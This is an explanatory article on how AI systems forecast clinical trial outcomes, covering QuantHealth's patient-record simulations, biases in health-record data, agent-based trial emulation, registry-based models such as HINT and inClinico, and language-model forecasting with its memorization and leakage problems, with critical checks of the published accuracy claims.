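He is right that the predictions are not definitive, as pelacarsen showed, but a drugmaker can use a forecast that isn't certain. If about 80% of the trials that a model gave an 80% chance of failing did fail, its forecasts would be valuable to a company choosing between two drugs. But nobody can check whether BioinvestGPT's model is that reliable without probabilities for its forecasts.

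Plump's confidence is also a forecast, and he has a commercial interest in the drug. He said that human genetics had identified TYK2 as a target, and people who inherit a less active form of the enzyme have a lower risk of several autoimmune diseases. Genetics also supported pelacarsen, which lowered its target but did not prevent heart attacks. The case for TYK2 is better because drugs that block it have already helped patients with psoriasis. In bowel disease, however, the most direct evidence is deucravacitinib's failure, which supports BioinvestGPT's forecast.

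## QuantHealth: simulations learned from patient records

Another way to forecast a bowel disease trial is to look at how patients fared on earlier drugs. QuantHealth builds its simulations from insurance claims and health records, whereas BioinvestGPT's stated starting point is DNA. QuantHealth promises on its website to "Predict How Any Patient Will Respond to Any Therapy". Its chief executive, Orr Inbar, stood by that claim when Buntz interviewed him for *The startup QuantHealth claims it can predict how any patient will respond* (2026), saying, "It's a reality." Buntz noted that independent, peer-reviewed validation remains limited.

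QuantHealth works with 12 of the 20 largest drug companies, and in August it raised $45 million from investors including Sanofi's venture arm, according to *QuantHealth Secures $45M for AI Clinical Simulation Platform* (Pennic, 2026).

### From a medical record to a trial result

QuantHealth has de-identified data on about 350 million people, according to Frost & Sullivan's *Entrepreneurial Company of the Year* (2024), a promotional write-up for an award to the company. Insurance claims list billed diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays, and health records add laboratory results and doctors' notes. A model can use these records to learn how ulcerative colitis usually develops in, say, a 50-year-old woman who has tried two drugs that didn't work.

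The records also show how patients responded to drugs that many people already take. Few records include a new drug, so QuantHealth uses a knowledge graph, a network that links drugs to the proteins they act on and those proteins to diseases. The new drug's position in the network shows which older drugs it resembles, and the model can estimate its effect from how patients responded to those.

Frost & Sullivan's write-up doesn't explain the calculation, but a simple version for zasocitinib might take a weighted average of the results for two related drugs, deucravacitinib, which failed in bowel disease, and risankizumab, which works. Suppose deucravacitinib raised the share of patients who respond by 2 percentage points and risankizumab raised it by 14 (both figures are invented). If the modeller gives deucravacitinib three quarters of the weight, the predicted gain for zasocitinib is 5 points.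 In a trial with 200 patients per arm and a 30% response on placebo, that gives a 19% chance of success. Reversing the weights raises the predicted gain to 11 points and the chance of success to 64%. Patient records can't determine the right weights, because those depend on why deucravacitinib failed.

Next, the software selects people who would qualify for the trial. Age and diagnosis are easy to check, but other entry criteria may appear only in a doctor's notes, according to *Designing target trials using electronic health records*. Language models can help find this information. *TRIALSCOPE* (Schneider, 2025) describes a system that extracted data from the unstructured parts of medical records and reproduced the results of lung and pancreatic cancer trials.

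Clinical trials may exclude most people with the disease they study. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona checked 150 adults with moderate to severe ulcerative colitis against the criteria of seven Phase 3 trials, and only 42.7% qualified for at least one, according to HealthDay's *Most adults with moderate to severe ulcerative colitis ineligible for RCTs* (2026). A model trained on everyone with the disease would therefore learn largely from people those trials would have turned away.

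The model then predicts each selected patient's outcome on the drug and on the comparator. Suppose three virtual patients have a 50%, 30% and 10% chance of responding on placebo, and a 55%, 50% and 12% chance on the drug. The averages are 30% and 39%, so the predicted benefit is 9 percentage points. Most of that comes from the second patient, and a trial that enrolled only people like her would show a benefit of 20 points. A simulation can therefore suggest better entry criteria as well as forecast a result. In 2024, QuantHealth needed one to two months to build the model for each trial, after which users could test thousands of variations in minutes.

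### The evolocumab trial

Beasley reports that QuantHealth has published simulations of ulcerative colitis and cholesterol drug trials, but gives no results for either. The cholesterol study is probably a preprint by Perlman and ten colleagues, posted on medRxiv in late August 2026. Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026), a summary of the preprint, doesn't name the team's employer. But Perlman's team combined patient records with a knowledge graph centred on drugs, as QuantHealth does.

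They simulated VESALIUS-CV, a trial of evolocumab, an antibody that lowers LDL cholesterol. The trial enrolled 12,257 people who had diseased arteries or diabetes but had never had a heart attack or stroke. Participants got evolocumab or a placebo on top of their other cholesterol treatment, and the median follow-up was 4.6 years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Effect of Evolocumab in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk* (2025). The table compares the forecast with the results in *Evolocumab in Patients without a Previous Myocardial Infarction or Stroke*.

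| | Forecast | Result, 3-point endpoint | Result, 4-point endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Confidence interval | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.73 to 0.89 |
| People with an event on evolocumab | | 336 | 747 |
| People with an event on placebo | | 443 | 907 |

The 3-point endpoint counts heart attacks, strokes caused by a clot and deaths from coronary heart disease. The 4-point endpoint adds procedures to reopen arteries. Yesil Science compares the forecast with the 3-point result, but says only that the forecast was for "major adverse cardiovascular events". The forecast was off by 0.03 for either endpoint, underestimating the benefit for one and overestimating it for the other.

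That is very close, and some of that must be luck. If the true hazard ratio was exactly 0.78, a trial with 779 events would come this close to it only about 42% of the time. The forecast's confidence interval is too narrow to use as a prediction range for the trial's result. Even someone who knew the true ratio was 0.78 should have expected a result anywhere from 0.68 to 0.90.

Evolocumab was also a fairly easy drug to forecast. It has been on the market since 2015, and doctors were already prescribing it to prevent heart attacks and strokes, so the records could include people who had taken it. Inbar told Buntz that predicting responses to a marketed drug is "the easy version" of the problem. Earlier trials had also tested whether lowering LDL cholesterol leads to fewer heart attacks, while nobody had tested the equivalent step for pelacarsen and Lp(a). Kausik Ray's figure for LDL drugs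 was a 22% lower risk for each 38 mg/dL reduction. A simple calculation from that figure gives a hazard ratio of 0.78 for a fall of 38 mg/dL and 0.68 for a fall of 60. The actual result on the 3-point endpoint lies between them.

It is less certain that this was a prospective forecast. Yesil Science says that the researchers ran the simulation before the results became public, using a locked model (one they had stopped changing), but gives no date for the lock. Amgen, which makes evolocumab, had announced the trial's success by 2 October 2025, when Patient Care Online (2025) reported that the full results would follow on 8 November. The preprint came out more than nine months after that. A dated copy of the forecast from before October 2025 would show that it came first, as the copies that BioinvestGPT gave Reuters did for its July forecasts. The simulation matched the trial's result accurately,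 but without such a copy, the only evidence that it preceded the result is the researchers' account.

The same preprint reports a retrospective test on 22 heart trials, covering 24 treatment comparisons. The model's predictions of success had a precision of 0.79, so about one in five predicted successes was a failure. Its sensitivity was 0.89, so it missed about one in nine real successes. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.83.

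None of these numbers shows how often the model recognised a failure, which is what a company deciding whether to cancel a trial most needs to know. If 12 of the 24 comparisons were successes, the scores imply that the model recognised about 9 of the 12 failures. If 17 were successes, it recognised only about 3 of 7, and predicting success every time would also have given an F1 score of 0.83.

Yesil Science also cites "strong patient-level discrimination", with scores between 0.80 and 0.90. The score is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have an event than to one who doesn't. A model could score well by assigning a higher risk of heart attack to older people with diabetes, without using any information about the drug.

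### What "90% accuracy" means

QuantHealth's headline claims cover many more trials. In August 2024 it reported 85% accuracy on more than 100 simulated trials. In 2025 it raised this to "up to 90 percent" on more than 350, including 168 Phase 2 trials and 110 trials of drugs that were the first of their kind. Pennic reports the latest figure, up to 90% on more than 600 trials.

"Up to" could refer to the best disease area or the best year. The 2025 announcement doesn't define a correct prediction or say how many of the trials already had results when the company simulated them. It says that drug companies and outside reviewers were checking the platform.

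The 2024 figures are more detailed. *QuantHealth's AI simulates 100+ clinical trials with 85% accuracy* (Buntz, 2024) lists them next to industry-wide trial success rates, but accuracy and success rates measure different things. As with the lupus drugs, a fairer comparison is with a forecaster who always guesses the more common result. The last column of the table gives that forecaster's accuracy.

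| Trials | QuantHealth's claimed accuracy | Industry success rate | Accuracy of the constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 | 88% | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| Phase 3 | 83.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Cancer | 88% | 29.7% | 70.3% |
| Respiratory | 84% | 31.4% | 68.6% |
| Digestive | 83% | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| Immune and inflammatory | 80% | 42.2% | 57.8% |

QuantHealth is still ahead in every row, by 15 to 25 points. This would be impressive if the company had tested a typical mix of trials. But if it mainly picked trials with published results, successes were probably overrepresented, because companies are slower to publish failures. The right constant guess would then be different. The sample was also small. With 100 trials, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the margin is larger within each disease area.

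QuantHealth also reports that its simulation of a client's Phase 2 trial in an autoimmune disease identified a group of patients who were unlikely to respond. The drugmaker left them out, which QuantHealth says saved $31.4 million and 15 months of enrolment and made the predicted probability of success 2.8 times as high. For an average Phase 2 programme, that would be an increase from about 29% to 81%. But the higher probability also came from the simulator, and the announcement gives no result from the redesigned trial.

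Another client was planning a trial in acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. QuantHealth simulated more than 1,000 versions of the protocol and recommended one with 251 fewer participants and 16.5% greater efficacy. Buntz's 2024 article describes what appears to be the same case and reports that the smaller enrolment saved $200 million. That is about $800,000 for each participant removed, which is hard to believe as a trial cost.

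The predicted 16.5% gain in efficacy is likely to be exaggerated, because a company that simulates many designs and chooses the best tends to pick one whose efficacy the simulator overestimates. If 1,000 designs were equally good, but the simulator's estimate for each had an independent random error of about 5%, the best-looking design would appear about 16% better than average. The real exaggeration would be smaller because similar designs share many of their errors, but only a trial can show how much of the predicted gain holds up.

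### How records make useless drugs look good

In ordinary care, doctors and patients choose the treatment, rather than having it assigned at random as in a randomized trial. The reasons for their choices can be linked to patients' outcomes in ways that look like a drug effect. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* lists several biases of this kind.

One is confounding by indication, which arises when doctors prescribe a drug according to how ill patients are. Suppose that half of 10,000 patients have severe disease and a 20% risk of a heart attack, and the others have mild disease and a 5% risk. Doctors give a drug that does nothing to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The 5,000 people on the drug will have 850 heart attacks and the 5,000 not taking it will have 400, so the drug will seem to double the risk. If it were an expensive drug that mostly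 went to healthier patients, it would seem to halve the risk.

Researchers can correct for this by comparing patients whose illness was equally severe, but insurance claims often don't record severity. Adding more records with the same gap, even 350 million of them, makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

Immortal-time bias comes from measuring follow-up from the wrong moment. In a group of 1,000 patients, 10% die over a year at a steady rate, and half the group is due to start another useless drug after six months. Of those 500, 25 die before they can start, so a careless analyst counts them as untreated. The other 475 start the drug and 25 of them die, a death rate of 5.3%. The untreated group has 525 people and 75 deaths, or 14.3%. The drug seems to prevent almost two thirds of deaths because patients had to survive six months to join the treated group.

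Records also capture outcomes unevenly. People on a new drug may see their doctors more often, so their doctors notice more of their problems. If records capture 90% of colitis flare-ups in treated patients and 60% in everyone else, a drug with no effect will seem to increase flare-ups by 50%.

In retrospective tests, the answer can also leak into the training data. According to Frost & Sullivan, QuantHealth developed its simulator with data from 180,000 clinical trials. If these include the trial under test, the model may be reproducing a result from its training data. Leaks can also be indirect, because after a trial succeeds, doctors prescribe the drug to different patients and researchers add a link between the drug and the disease to knowledge graphs. To prevent this, developers have to remove all data recorded on or after the day of the result. Even then, they know which drugs worked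 and can keep adjusting the model until its predictions match the results. Yesil Science's summary mentions no cut-off date for the 22 heart trials.

### EmulatRx and trial emulation

Target trial emulation avoids some of these biases. Researchers write down the randomised trial they would ideally run, including who can enter, what treatments they get and when follow-up starts, and then apply that plan to the records. In the immortal-time example, they would start follow-up at six months for everyone still alive. There would then be 25 deaths among the 475 people who start the drug and 25 among the 475 who don't.

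Doing this by hand takes a team of specialists. A group at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York built EmulatRx, which does much of the work with five AI agents, each running on a large language model. The group published it in *Nature Communications* on 7 July 2026. *TrialGenie* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version with the same five agents.

A supervisor agent takes the researcher's request and coordinates the other agents. The "Trialist" finds similar past trials and extracts their entry criteria, treatments and outcomes. Extracting the criteria takes care, since a phrase such as "allergy to vitamin C, hydrocortisone, or thiamine" contains three separate exclusions. The "Informatician" turns each criterion into a database query. When too many patients lack a measurement, it can ask the "Clinician" to search the medical literature for a substitute.

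The "Statistician" then estimates the treatment effect. It can match each treated patient with an untreated one who had a similar probability of getting the drug, based on age, test results and other recorded characteristics. This deals with the confounding described above if the records contain the characteristics that guided the doctor's choice. The agent can also measure how much each entry criterion changes the estimated effect, and suggest dropping or loosening some. Some criteria will seem important by chance, so EmulatRx runs the same risk as QuantHealth's search through a thousand protocols.

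Li and colleagues tried the earlier system on septic shock, acute heart failure, fluid in the lungs and kidney injury, using MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records from Boston. Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design* says that the 2026 study added Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. It also says that EmulatRx reproduced "many previously reported treatment effects" and flagged cases in which a treatment helped one group of patients but posed risks to another. It doesn't say how many effects the researchers tried to reproduce or how close the estimates were, so readers can't judge from it how well the method works.

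The Weill Cornell team makes more modest claims than QuantHealth. Experts can pause EmulatRx and correct its decisions, and the system learns from the corrections. According to Weill Cornell Medicine, the system still needs testing on other health systems' data before clinical or commercial use. Fei Wang, who led the work, said "we still need randomized controlled trials". Emulation needs patients who have already taken the treatment, so it could have helped design a better trial of an old heart drug but could not have forecast the result of the del-desiran trial.

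The Mayo Clinic has published a clearer score for a similar method. Its researchers used the records of nearly 60,000 people with heart failure to emulate 226 completed Phase 3 trials of 17 drugs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic tests AI to predict drug efficacy for heart failure*. The emulations gave the right answer for all 17 drugs, seven of which had worked in the real trials. Someone who guessed "no benefit" every time would have been right about ten. But 17 drugs is a small sample, and a method that is right 84% of the time would get all 17 right about once in twenty attempts. The test was also retrospective. The Mayo team hopes to use the method to choose which existing drugs to test for new purposes, and those trials would provide results that nobody knows yet.

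## Predicting trial results without simulated patients

Researchers can forecast a trial's result from its written description, without any real or simulated patient data. Public registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov describe thousands of past trials, so anyone can train a model on them. Training such a model costs far less than simulating biology. Its forecasts are also the baseline for judging virtual trials, because a simulation adds nothing to a forecast if a model that uses only the registry entry is just as accurate.

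### HINT

*HINT* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) described an early neural network meant to predict trial results for almost any disease and in all three phases. For a trial of zasocitinib in ulcerative colitis, the inputs would be the molecule's atoms and bonds, the medical code for the disease, and the sentences that set out who can join. A separate network turns each input into a list of 100 numbers. The list for the disease also draws on broader headings in the coding system. Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis share a heading, so past Crohn's trials affect the forecast for colitis.

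The researchers first trained parts of HINT on related problems. One part used laboratory results to estimate how well the body absorbs a molecule, where it spreads, how quickly it breaks down and leaves, and whether it is toxic. Another used past trials to estimate how often drugs for each disease succeed. A final network combines all of this, gives more weight to the connections that helped in training, and estimates the probability of success.

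Fu and colleagues counted a trial as a success if its primary endpoint had a p-value below 0.05. They trained the Phase 3 model on older trials and tested it on 1,141 trials registered after April 2014.

HINT handles only small molecules, the kind of drug that usually comes as a pill. It could not have forecast any of the six results in BioinvestGPT's first set, which were all for vaccines, antibodies or drugs made from genetic material. Its inputs also leave out the protein the drug acts on, so a forecast for zasocitinib could draw on deucravacitinib's failure in bowel disease only through similarities between the molecules and the trials, not through the fact that both drugs block the same enzyme.

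### How to read the scores

The scores for these models are easy to misread. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four language models whether each of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials would finish. 509 did and 166 stopped early, so always predicting that a trial would finish would be correct 75.4% of the time.

The table compares this constant guess with an invented forecaster who expects 166 trials to stop and is right about half of them.

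| Measure | Always "it will finish" | Expects 166 to stop, half correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| F1 for finishing | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 67% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The second forecaster is more useful because it found 83 of the trials that stopped, yet both have the same accuracy and the constant guess has the higher F1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for trials that finished and the F1 for trials that stopped. Balanced accuracy is the average share of each group that the forecaster got right. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the forecaster gives a randomly chosen trial that finished a higher probability of finishing than a randomly chosen trial that stopped, with ties counting as half, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

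AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model that gave every finished trial 60% and every stopped trial 59% would have a perfect AUC, even though its probabilities would be of little use for planning a budget. The Brier score tests the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast of 75.4% for every trial in Fezzi's set would score 0.185. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a respectable AUC of 0.767, but it answered exactly 0% or 100% for most trials, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than that of the constant forecast.

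HINT's F1 of 0.683 in Phase 3 was better than the 0.57 it would have scored by predicting success for all 1,141 test trials, of which 457 succeeded. But its AUC of 0.726 was barely above the 0.719 that Fu and colleagues got from XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. HINT's AUC rose to 0.759 when they removed the final network that was supposed to combine everything.

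A later version of HINT scored an F1 of 0.847 on Phase 3 trials, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*. That may be a real improvement, or the new test set may have contained more successful trials, since predicting success every time would also score 0.847 if 73% of the trials succeeded.

### Language models read the protocol

HINT uses the entry criteria but not most of the trial's description. In May 2024, *Language Interaction Network for Clinical Trial Approval Estimation* presented a model that also uses written descriptions of the trial and the drug. It doesn't need a molecular diagram, so it can cover antibodies and other biologics.

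In *CTP-LLM*, Reinisch, He and colleagues (2024) relied more on a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on eleven fields from each trial's registry entry, including its name, summary and entry criteria. The model then answered yes or no to whether the drug would move on to the next phase. It was right 67% of the time overall and 75% of the time for moves from Phase 3 to approval.

They chose this question because earlier researchers had often treated any completed trial as a success, although a completed trial can show that the drug is useless. Their own definition can also mislabel trials, because it counted all of a drug's earlier trials in a disease as successes if the drug reached a later phase, unless the registry listed a trial as terminated. The lupus drug dapirolizumab did poorly in Phase 2, but its makers moved it to a later phase anyway, so this rule would count the Phase 2 trial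 as a success.

General-purpose language models were then bad at spotting failures. Yu (2024) compared several of them with HINT, and GPT-4o was the best of them. It recognised 93.1% of the successes, but its balanced accuracy was 57.3%, which means it recognised only about 22% of the failures. HINT was better at spotting failures but weak on cancer trials. Biogen's Diana Gallagher worried that algorithms would be too ready to predict that lupus drugs fail. GPT-4o was too ready to predict success, so a drugmaker that used it to screen trials would have cancelled few of the ones that failed.

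Language models can also build a conventional model to make the forecast instead of making it themselves. In *AUTOCT* (2025), AI agents propose a list of facts about a trial for the model to use, study a forecast the model got wrong, and revise the list. One agent suggested adding the success rate of earlier trials in the same field and dropping participants' gender. A person can read the resulting list and see what the forecast depends on, which is hard to do with GPT-3.5.

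### When the model already knows the result

A language model can also get a forecast right because its training data included the result. Fezzi tested for this by giving each model a trial's design without its title, registry number or number of participants, and asking which trial it was. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the lowest, for 43%. Nobody could work out the number from the design, so the models must have remembered these trials.

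The models had often memorized the outcome too. When Fezzi gave them only the registry number and title, they forecast completion about as well as when they had the rest of the design except the number of participants. So a high score on old trials is weak evidence that a model can judge a trial's design.

A trial's registry entry first lists how many people the company plans to enrol, but after the trial ends it lists how many actually joined, which can reveal whether the trial was completed or stopped. The typical stopped trial in Fezzi's set had enrolled 47% of its planned number, while the typical completed trial had enrolled 102%. Ranking the trials by that ratio alone gave an AUC of 0.755, higher than the 0.716 of a decision-tree model that used all the fields. Reinisch and colleagues had left out the number of participants for this reason.

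Some obvious ways to keep later information out of a test don't work. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that telling a language model to ignore later events is not enough, because the model can't reliably judge which parts of its knowledge are too recent to use. Limiting a web search to pages from before a certain date still lets some later material through, because page dates are unreliable. Testing a model on trials whose results recently appeared in the registry also fails, because companies may have announced those results long before.

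A fair test needs trials that ended after the model's training data cut-off. OpenAI gives a cut-off of 1 December 2025 for GPT-5.5, Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Anthropic gives June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek doesn't state one. The table shows AUCs from Fezzi's tests, all without the number of participants.

| Model | 675 older trials | 136 trials that ended from December 2025 | 43 of those that ended from July 2026 |
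|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 | 0.634 |
| Decision trees | 0.556 | 0.566 | 0.507 |

The middle column is a fair test for GPT-5.5, whose AUC fell from 0.844 to 0.647, only slightly better than chance. For Claude, only the last column is fair, and its AUC of 0.824 is based on only nine stopped trials, so the confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 0.94. The trials in the last column are a subset of those in the middle one.

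Lost memory may not explain the whole drop, because the newer trials could be harder to forecast. Fezzi also checked whether memory explained why Claude did better than GPT-5.5. Claude's lead was only 0.01 on trials that ended between the two cut-offs, whose results could have been in Claude's training data but not GPT-5.5's. It was 0.24 on trials too recent for either model's training data. Memory should have produced the opposite pattern, so Claude's advantage looks like better judgement, though this comparison depends on the same nine stopped trials.

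Even a perfect score on this test would not help much with drugs like del-desiran. Most trials that stop early do so for reasons other than the drug. In Fezzi's wider dataset, 16% of the stopped trials cited a lack of efficacy, while 28% cited trouble finding patients. HARBOR and HORIZON both ran to the end, so the correct prediction for each would have been that it would finish.

### CT Open and DeepImagine

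Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed *CT Open*, a public competition to predict trial results rather than trial completion. Four times a year, anyone can submit forecasts made by any method. The organisers then wait three months and score only the trials whose results first became public in that time. The questions concern particular endpoints, such as whether the drug did significantly better than the placebo on a given measure.

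It is hard to establish that nobody has published a trial's result, because official registries can lag by years and the first mention may be in a company's accounts or a blog. CT Open uses language models to search the web, adds searches of medical databases, and drops any trial with an earlier result. To check this process, the researchers searched by hand for results from 50 trials that had passed this screening, spending two to four hours on some of them. They found nothing for 49 and removed the other after finding a blurry photograph on LinkedIn of a conference poster that seemed to show partial results.

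Before opening the competition, they tried several methods on two sets of past questions. The table gives macro-F1 on the newer set, for trials with no public results before 31 August 2025. A random forest also combines decision trees.

| Method | Did the trial meet the endpoint? | Did the drug beat the comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Simple neural network | 0.65 | 0.65 |
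| o3-mini | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The language models were better at one kind of question and worse at the other. All three date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger models. Letting o3-mini search the web in up to 25 steps raised its score on the second question only to 0.73 and cost more than $1,000. The searches found evidence unavailable to a model trained on registry entries, such as a patient's blog about taking part in a similar trial.

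Wang and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.5 to show the danger of leakage. Claude's training data ran to August 2025, so the data could have included results for the older set of questions, which had a January cut-off. When predicting whether trials met their endpoints, Claude had a macro-F1 of 0.70 on the older set and 0.54 on the newer one. But GPT-5's score also fell, from 0.65 to 0.52, so most of Claude's drop probably came from harder questions.

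Some of the same researchers then found a better way to use past trials. Showing a language model the results of similar trials helped little, because the model handled the differences between the trials badly. *DeepImagine* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had the model adjust for one difference at a time.

Suppose a company plans to test a new lupus antibody in 400 people, half of them on placebo, with SRI-4 at week 52 as the endpoint. In an earlier trial of a similar antibody in 200 people, 50% of treated patients had fewer inflamed joints at week 24. (The numbers here are invented.) The language model first adjusts this result for a trial of 400 people and leaves it at 50%. It then swaps in the new antibody, which it estimates is slightly weaker, and gets 46%. It then changes the endpoint to SRI-4 at week 52, which is harder to meet, and gets 41%. The same steps for the placebo group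 give 35%. With 200 people in each arm, a gap of 6 points is too small to be significant, so the model forecasts that the trial will miss its endpoint.

DeepImagine repeats this from up to seven different past trials and averages the results. With GPT-5 making the estimates, it scored a macro-F1 of 0.790 on 701 questions about whether one treatment beat another. GPT-5 scored 0.694 when it answered directly and 0.724 when it was given the past trials but didn't work through the steps. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, scored 0.708. HINT, which the researchers had adapted to these questions, scored 0.595.

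A macro-F1 of 0.790 here means roughly 80% of the answers were right, while always answering "yes" would have been right 63% of the time. This is a good result on trials whose outcomes GPT-5 could not have read in training. However, the researchers had helped to build CT Open and had the answers while they developed the method. If they adjusted it in response to those answers, even without meaning to, the score will be a little too high. An entry in one of CT Open's live rounds would show whether it is. Human analysts and companies that simulate patients could enter too, and all would answer the same questions before the same deadline.

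### inClinico's published forecasts

Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, began publishing dated forecasts in 2016. Its system, inClinico, predicts whether a drug will advance from Phase 2 to Phase 3. *AI-Powered inClinico Aims To Solve The Phase 2-To-3 Transition Problem* (Borfitz, 2023) reports that the system combines separate scores for the trial's design, its entry criteria and the choice of biological target. The target score, which comes from a knowledge graph like QuantHealth's, affects the forecast most. So inClinico uses the drug's mechanism, which HINT leaves out, but doesn't simulate what the drug does in a patient.

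For its first test of inClinico, Insilico trained the system on trials up to 2017 and had it predict results from 2018 to 2021. The AUC was 0.88 overall but about 0.72 for drugs that were the first of their kind. Models trained on past trials are bound to have trouble with drugs unlike those already tested, and *AI Models for Predicting Clinical Trial Success* warns that relying on these models could steer companies towards copies of existing drugs.

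The performance figures from old trials may also be too high. Borfitz lists patient numbers and enrolment speed among inClinico's inputs. If Insilico used the final values instead of the planned ones, the test had the same data leak that Fezzi found.

The forecasts made in advance avoid this problem. In 2022 Insilico published predictions for more than 40 Phase 2 trials at small and medium-sized biotech companies. By August 2023, 14 of the trials had reported results, and inClinico's predictions were correct for 11, or 79%. *New AI tool InClinico predicts clinical trial outcomes with 79% accuracy* (Buntz, 2023) quotes Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, as saying that the studies covered 17 trials. But 13 out of 17 is 76% and 14 out of 17 is 82%, so the 79% almost certainly refers to the 14 trials.

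With only 14 trials, the true accuracy could be from about 49% to 95%. If these trials failed as often as Phase 2 programmes usually do, someone who predicted failure every time would have had about a 42% chance of getting at least 11 right. The result would be more impressive if the 14 included many successes and inClinico had predicted them correctly.

Zhavoronkov told Buntz that scoring a trial as a success depended on its efficacy and safety results, whether the company went on to Phase 3, and whether its share price jumped at the news. The share price can be misleading, since Biogen's shares ended up higher after its mixed litifilimab results.

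Most of the remaining trials should have reported results by now, and a score for all of the 2022 forecasts would be about three times as informative as the one from 2023. In another prediction, inClinico forecast success for LNP023, a first-of-its-kind drug for a rare blood disease, which the FDA approved in December 2023 as Fabhalta.

Insilico also compared its forecasts with the market by calculating what an investor would have earned by trading on them. For each trial it chose the cheapest available options, which are contracts that pay off if a share price rises or falls far enough. This imaginary portfolio returned 35% over nine months. (Borfitz says that Insilico used "put" options for expected successes, but those pay off when shares fall, so she probably reversed the two types.)

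Making money is in one respect a harder test than being right, because option prices already reflect what investors expect, so a forecaster who only repeats the common view should not make a profit. But cheap options usually expire worthless and occasionally pay many times their cost, so one or two lucky bets could account for the whole 35%. Insilico did not invest real money, partly because nobody could be sure when the results would come out.

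Zhavoronkov estimated that the system could usefully predict 20–25% of trials, those of single small-molecule drugs with a new and specific target. It would not have helped a company decide about a vaccine or a combination of cancer drugs.

### The Virtual Biotech

Stanford researchers have used AI agents to study past trials on a much larger scale. In *The Virtual Biotech*, Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues (2026) organised the agents like a drug company. One acts as chief scientific officer and passes questions to others that specialise in genetics, chemistry, disease biology or clinical data. James Zou, who led the work, told The Stanford Daily that the system can use thousands of agents and do everything from finding drug targets to designing clinical studies (*Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery*).

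In a project described in Scripps AI Enablement's *The Virtual Biotech*, more than 37,000 AI agents extracted the outcomes of 55,984 clinical trials and linked them to data on the genes that the drugs targeted. Drugs aimed at genes active mainly in one type of cell, rather than throughout the body, were 40% more likely to get from Phase 1 to Phase 2 and 48% more likely to reach Phase 4, the studies done after approval. They also had 32% lower rates of side effects, which makes biological sense because a drug that acts on fewer types of cell has fewer ways to do harm.

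A difference like this is useful to a company choosing among hundreds of targets, but it does little to predict the result of any one trial. If about 7% of drugs normally reach the market, a 48% improvement raises that to about 10%, so the large majority of both kinds of drug still fail. The pattern may also have other causes. For example, genes of the first kind might be more common among targets in blood diseases, where drugs succeed more often anyway.

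The agents also examined a terminated ulcerative colitis trial of a drug that blocks OSMRβ, part of a receptor for inflammatory signals. They suggested why the trial might have failed and proposed using biological markers to choose patients more likely to respond.

This was much easier than forecasting the failure, because the agents didn't have to decide whether the drug would work. Almost any drug has some weakness that could explain a failure, such as a target that matters only in some patients or too low a dose. Successful drugs have such weaknesses too, but people rarely look for them after a trial succeeds. BioinvestGPT's explanation of the pelacarsen result had the same problem.

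The researchers could test the agents' reasoning on colitis trials that have not yet reported results, recording which ones the agents expect to fail and why. If the agents found fatal flaws in the drugs that later succeeded as often as in those that failed, their account of the OSMRβ trial would deserve little weight. A more direct test would be a new trial of the drug that measures the proposed markers in every patient before treatment. If the agents' theory is right, patients with the right markers will benefit more than the rest.

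## Digital twins and what regulators accept

All of the forecasts above depend on an assumption about what the drug does. Unlearn, a company that builds digital twins, uses them to predict only how each participant would fare on placebo, and the real trial measures the drug's effect. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, formally endorsed PROCOVA (prognostic covariate adjustment), Unlearn's method for using these predictions to make a trial's result more precise.

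A twin of this kind contains no information about the drug, so it could not have forecast the del-desiran result, though it could have given a trial like HARBOR a better chance of detecting a modest benefit.

### How PROCOVA works

EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) divides the method into three steps.

1. Train a model on past control patients. These are people who got a placebo or standard care in earlier trials, or whom researchers simply followed over time. The model learns to predict a patient's outcome from measurements that doctors took at the start.
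2. Plan the size of the new trial. Statisticians check the model on patients who were not in its training data and measure the correlation, *r*, between predicted and actual outcomes. The higher *r* is, the fewer participants the trial needs.
3. Adjust the result. The model gives each new participant a predicted outcome on placebo, using only measurements from before treatment. When the trial ends, the analysis takes those predictions into account.

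The adjustment is an ordinary regression:

outcome = *a* + *τ* × treatment + *b* × prediction + error

Treatment is 1 for people on the drug and 0 for people on placebo, so *τ* is the drug's effect. The regression estimates *a*, *b* and *τ* from the new trial's data.

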